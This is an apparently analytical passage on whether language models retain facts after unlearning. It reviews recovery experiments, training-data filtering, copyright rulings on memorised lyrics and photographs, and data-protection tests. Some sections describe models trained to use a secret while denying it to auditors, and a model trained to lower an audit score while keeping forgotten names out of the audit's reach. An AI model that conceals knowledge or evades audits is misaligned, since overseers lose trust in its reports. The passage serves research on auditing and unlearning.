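A person could be in any of these states. She may have forgotten the name so thoroughly that relearning it would take as long as learning it did. She may have it on the tip of her tongue, or know it and keep quiet because she is setting the quiz. Or she may remember learning "Ouagadougou" at school but have since heard, and accepted, that the government moved. Piaget was in a similar state when he could still picture a kidnapping attempt that he knew had never happened.

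The outcomes have different names on the three readings of a stored fact:

| Outcome | The stored fact is a belief | The stored fact is a memory without belief | There is only an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | The belief has ended | The memory has ended | The ability is lost |
| Present but not retrieved | A stored belief that doesn't come to mind | A memory out of reach | A blocked ability, which would return easily |
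| Retrieved but withheld | A concealed belief | A memory in use, with or without belief | An ability that the answer doesn't show |
| Retained but no longer treated as true | A different belief, such as one about what used to be the capital | A memory that has outlasted any belief | An ability to produce the name for other purposes |

The last outcome best separates the belief reading from the memory reading. Rowlands holds that retaining a fact is the same as believing it, so on his view nobody can retain a fact and stop believing it. He would have to say that some other belief has taken its place, whereas someone who thinks memory can exist without belief would not.

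If knowledge is an ability, saying that a fact is "present but not retrieved" can only mean that the model would easily regain that ability. Researchers can measure roughly this. Many tests of unlearning check whether a model relearns removed facts faster than it would learn new ones, as people do with forgotten word pairs.

### Whether unlearning takes information out of the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second model, trained in a world where the answer was 1949. If unlearning had really removed the date from both models, nobody could tell from their weights which model had come from which world. In symbols,

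I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that were meant to be independent, so that learning some would not help anyone guess the rest. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model recalled facts from that fifth, it had presumably retained them despite the unlearning.

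The facts included the years of major twentieth-century events, exam questions from several subjects, and questions about hazardous topics. The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three ways of unlearning. One trained the model to make the unwanted text less likely and other text more likely. Another, called RMU, disrupted the activations that unwanted topics produce. The third trained the model on wrong answers. The main comparison included only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on facts they were supposed to keep.

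They then compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The recovery rate for facts learned in pre-training was at least 88 per cent with every method. Deeb and Roger conclude that these methods mostly hid the information. Unlearning more aggressively didn't help much. Even when RMU damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on other facts fell to 25 per cent, accuracy on the unlearned years stayed high after retraining.

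A recovery rate of 88 per cent overstates how much information survived, because the tests were multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 75 per cent and the unlearned one 66 per cent, which gives a recovery rate of 88 per cent. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the rate to 41 out of 50, or 82 per cent. A model that had lost everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 33 per cent. The correction is too small to change the conclusion about facts from pre-training, but it matters for low rates.

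Deeb and Roger also taught models the birth years of randomly named people and then made the models unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years reached an accuracy of at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so the other two methods may have left little to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by later training are more superficial than those from pre-training, and easier to remove. If so, researchers who test an unlearning method on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it removes facts from pre-training.

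The test shows more reliably that information survived than that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger made one model hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining still recovered the hidden birthdays, with accuracy rising from 35 to 83 per cent. They are unsure whether this would hold for facts that a model hid in a more natural way.

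### Recovery and re-teaching

A test meant to recover facts from a model might teach it those facts instead. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model older than a popular set of questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 couldn't have known anything about these authors, yet after training on questions about some of them, it did significantly better on questions about the others. Since there was nothing to recover, the questions must have had regularities that made the answers easier to guess.

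Prompts can carry information too. In one earlier test, an optimised prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 per cent on about 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and that the correct answers it elicited amount to about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore, in principle, have contained the answers. The estimate doesn't show that it did, but a correct answer after so much intervention is weak evidence about what the weights retain.

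Deeb and Roger could rule out re-teaching for the invented birthdays because they had a model that had never learned them. The same control is harder to arrange for facts from pre-training because it would require training a comparable model without those facts.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, had such a control for invented authors and used it to examine 398 publicly released models that had unlearned them by eight different methods. They asked each model questions that pointed to an author without giving the name. When the model didn't produce the name, they translated activations from its middle and later layers into a ranking of words, and checked whether any part of the name was in the top ten. Suppose this happens for 60 per cent of questions in the original model, 10 per cent in a model that never read about the authors, and 45 per cent in an unlearned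 one. The unlearned model's score is then

(45 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.70

so on this measure it is still much closer to the original than to a model that never knew.

The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the unlearned models scored higher than the model that had never read about the authors. Scores varied widely by unlearning method. Negative preference optimisation had a median of 0, while a method that trained models to say "I don't know" had a median of 1. Those models had learned to say they didn't know, but the name remained as accessible inside the network as before.

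Song and colleagues then trained some of the models on a portion of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest, and did the same with the model that had never known any of them. The higher a model's score, the fewer training steps it needed before the other answers came back, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But the score predicted which answers would come back barely better than guessing, at 0.504 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, and that reopening it for some facts reopens it for others. An auditor could then warn a company that its model was likely to recover unlearned facts, but couldn't tell the woman who asked for a deletion whether her address would be among them.

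The researchers also trained a model directly to lower its audit score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that later returned rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The training had evidently kept the names out of the places the audit covered.

Real removal seems possible in some cases. In two groups of models that a separate test had identified as deeply changed, only 2.5 per cent of the answers came back in one group and none in the other. However, models typically learn about these invented authors in a short period of extra training, and Deeb and Roger found that kind of knowledge easiest to remove.

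### What else unlearning changes

A model that has become generally confused will also fail questions about the unlearned topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model very differently. Some hardly altered the weights' sensitivity to any of the text examined. Others affected related topics as much as the target topic, or unrelated text almost as much.

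Even a fairly well-targeted method can leave a model in a state unlike ignorance. The researchers classed RMU's changes to Llama 3.1 8B as partly localised. After RMU, the model's perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for a model to predict, was about 10,000 times higher on the unwanted material and about 100 times higher on related material it was supposed to retain, but unchanged on general text. Someone who had never studied virology could still read a paragraph about viruses and guess roughly how the sentences would continue. Losing this ability is more like an injury than forgetting, and if the model later answers questions about viruses again, part of the recovery may just be repair.

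Unlearning can also be too narrow, acting mainly on the question the developer asked. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for most of the models it tested and with five unlearning methods, facts were easier to recover through multi-step reasoning questions than through direct ones. A developer might suppress the answer to "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and find that the model can still use it to answer a question about the capital's main river or airport. Edits have a similar weakness, since they often change the direct answer but not its implications.

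If the stored fact were a belief, unlearning would be an odd way to lose it. A person who no longer believes that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso stops relying on that in her reasoning, or at least tries to. These models still seem able to use the fact in inference after they have stopped stating it. A dispositionalist might say that the model partly believes the fact, while a representationalist could say that unlearning changed only what the model says, not what it believes.

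### Models that never read the information

The clearest way to keep information out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for areas of biology that someone might misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and left the text unfiltered for one of them. For the others, a program first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the collection. In the milder version, for the last part of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

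The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the excluded material, and about as well on everything else. They did no better than chance on tests that required them to judge each possible answer separately.

Filtering and unlearning differed when researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training had consistently undone earlier safeguards, while their filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. When they trained the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores didn't change, but models trained on unfiltered data and then trained to suppress the topic quickly recovered the knowledge. Unrelated text can't teach a model about viruses, so the suppressed models must have retained that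 knowledge.

The comparison gives some idea of what a model looks like when knowledge is really absent, and most unlearned models don't look like that. However, the experiment covered only one subject and used models that were small even for 2025. The filtered models also weren't the most resistant in every test, since some attacks on their activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that those attacks taught the models general tricks for choosing among options.

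Removing information from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using that information when it appears in the context. The filtered models answered well when the context included a passage containing the answer. Likewise, a model whose weights held nothing about Burkina Faso could read an encyclopedia article about the country and send a letter to the right city. During that session, it might meet every behavioural condition for believing that Ouagadougou is the capital.

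O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models a false version of the material. They rewrote scientific texts to contain errors and added them to the later part of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false texts often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the texts helped models exploit patterns in the tests. They also think they probably failed to implant coherent beliefs because they altered each document separately, without a consistent account behind the changes. Slocum and colleagues had much more success when they started from a detailed description of a world in which each false claim was true.

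Before training a model, developers who use filtering must decide which facts to exclude. If a woman later asks the company to delete her address, it can filter the address out of the next model's training data, but the current model has already been trained on it.

### A fact that a model uses but denies knowing

A model can also retain a fact and act on it, yet answer that it has no such information. Probes had already found signs of correct answers that models rarely or never gave, but nobody had trained those models to withhold them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to withhold information and tested whether an auditor could uncover it.

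One model learned to treat every user as female or, in another version, as male. Its training examples included health and lifestyle questions with advice that suited one sex, but never stated the user's sex, so the model had to infer it. It also learned to deny knowing the user's sex when asked. On new questions whose right answer depended on the user's sex, it did about as well as an ordinary model that had this information in its context, so it clearly used what it had learned.

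A second model had a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and gave hints about it but never said it. The third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to answer in three sentences, without revealing the instruction. Because the third model's secret was in its prompt, only the first two cases are relevant to what weights can store.

The auditor was another, smaller language model. For each attempt it was given one exchange and further evidence, either from the model's activations or from text elicited in a different way. When the exchange was an attempt to get the model to reveal its secret directly, the best methods let the auditor succeed more than 90 per cent of the time for the user's sex and the encoded instruction, but they mostly failed for the secret word. The most successful methods needed only the model's text. Evidence from activations helped less, although it improved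 on the exchange alone for the user's sex and the encoded instruction.

Guessing the user's sex would be right half the time, because there were only two possible answers. The auditor had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and only the closest counted. More importantly, the auditor always knew that there was a secret and what kind of secret it was. It could infer which sex the model assumed, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered the assumption without a hint, and an auditor of a commercial model would start without one.

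An auditor also cannot conclude that a model lacks a fact just because the auditor finds no sign of it inside the network. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, especially in the case of the secret word, so the activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the word. This falls somewhere between failing to retrieve a fact and withholding it, because the model has learned to deny knowing the fact before retrieving it.

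The first model learned both its advice and its denial from examples, and it treated every user alike, including the men. Its behavior fits a model that believed the user was a woman and lied about it, but doesn't establish that it held that belief. To find out, an auditor would have to tell it that the user was a man and see whether the advice changed. If the advice stayed the same, the model would have something more like a habit. The success rates don't settle this, because the auditor only had to name the secret, not say what kind of state the model was in.

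### Whether weights contain a copy

Courts have begun to ask what a model retains, but for their purposes it doesn't matter whether the model believes it. In copyright law, the question is whether someone has copied a work. Song lyrics and photographs mostly aren't claims that anyone could believe, and a model can memorise a song without taking anything in it to be true.

In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions within a week. In the Munich case, GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs (AFP, *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, 2025). GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It also argued that the chatbot reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple requests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's note *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

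The court mostly agreed with GEMA. It held that the model itself contained a reproduction of the lyrics and that the chatbot's display of them was another. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that copyright law's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model. The court dismissed the claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. As of September 2026, the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

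In the English case, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and had dropped its claim about the images the program produced. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an article that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, as a set of weights is. But she rejected the claim because, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, the weights don't store copies of Getty's images.

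The judge in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* later gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues, according to Tobitt (2025), that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. The judge called the point important and said that no court had considered it before. Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, because a model might contain some works and not others. One case was about the lyrics of nine songs that a chatbot could recite, and the other was about a vast collection of photographs and a program whose output was no longer in dispute. Estimates of a few bits of memorised information per weight imply that a model can't hold copies of everything in a training set much larger than itself, but nine songs would take up a negligible part of a large model.

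People also disagree about what it means for a model to contain a text. The Munich court found that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the models, which closely ties being in a model to being retrievable from it. Critics object to calling this copying. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court treated incidental memorisation as infringement and stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its purpose. Watts might be sympathetic, since he thinks that someone who can fold a paper crane has kept a skill and not a crane. But a skill that produces the lyrics word for word on request does much of what a copy does, so the distinction may not matter to a songwriter who wants to be paid.

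European data protection authorities have had a similar argument about whether language models store personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that they don't, because a model's weights hold only relations between fragments of words. On that view, a person's right to have data corrected or erased applies to the inputs and outputs of a system using the model, but not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it, through direct extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

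The Board's test is close to what unlearning researchers measure. A model that has only learned to say "I don't know" might pass when users question it but fail when someone with its weights tries to extract the data. Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, but this doesn't show that a model storing the data has beliefs, because the same requirement applies to records in a filing cabinet.

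### Five questions for an audit

An auditor who asks whether a model "knows" something may be asking any of five questions. Each needs its own test:

| Question | Test that answers it | Error if another test stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact retained? | Compare how readily it returns with a model that never learned it | Taking a wrong answer or a refusal as proof that the fact is gone |
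| Can the model retrieve it? | Ask in many wordings, in both directions and through indirect questions, with no document in the context | Taking a successful probe as proof that the model can produce the answer |
| Does the model assert it? | Ask directly, under the conditions of normal use | Taking a recited lyric or a character's line as a claim, or the use of a fact as a sign that the model will admit to it |
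| Does the model act on it? | Set tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it | Taking a correct quiz answer as proof that plans and decisions will follow |
| Does it respond to evidence? | Present strong and weak evidence against it, and compare the effect with that on similar facts | Taking firmness as conviction, or taking use in action as proof that a correction would work |

Someone worried that a model has retained her address needs answers to the first two questions. Even if the model no longer treats the address as current, she still has reason to worry if a stranger can get it. A company that lets an assistant book travel needs to know about action and evidence, because an assistant that names the right capital in a quiz might still send a letter to the old capital.

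The right test for dangerous knowledge depends on who has access to the model's weights. If people can use the model only through a company's service, the company can watch for misuse and prevent further training, so it may be enough that users can't retrieve the information. Once anyone can download the model, the company can't recall the copies, so the test should be whether the model still contains the information at all.
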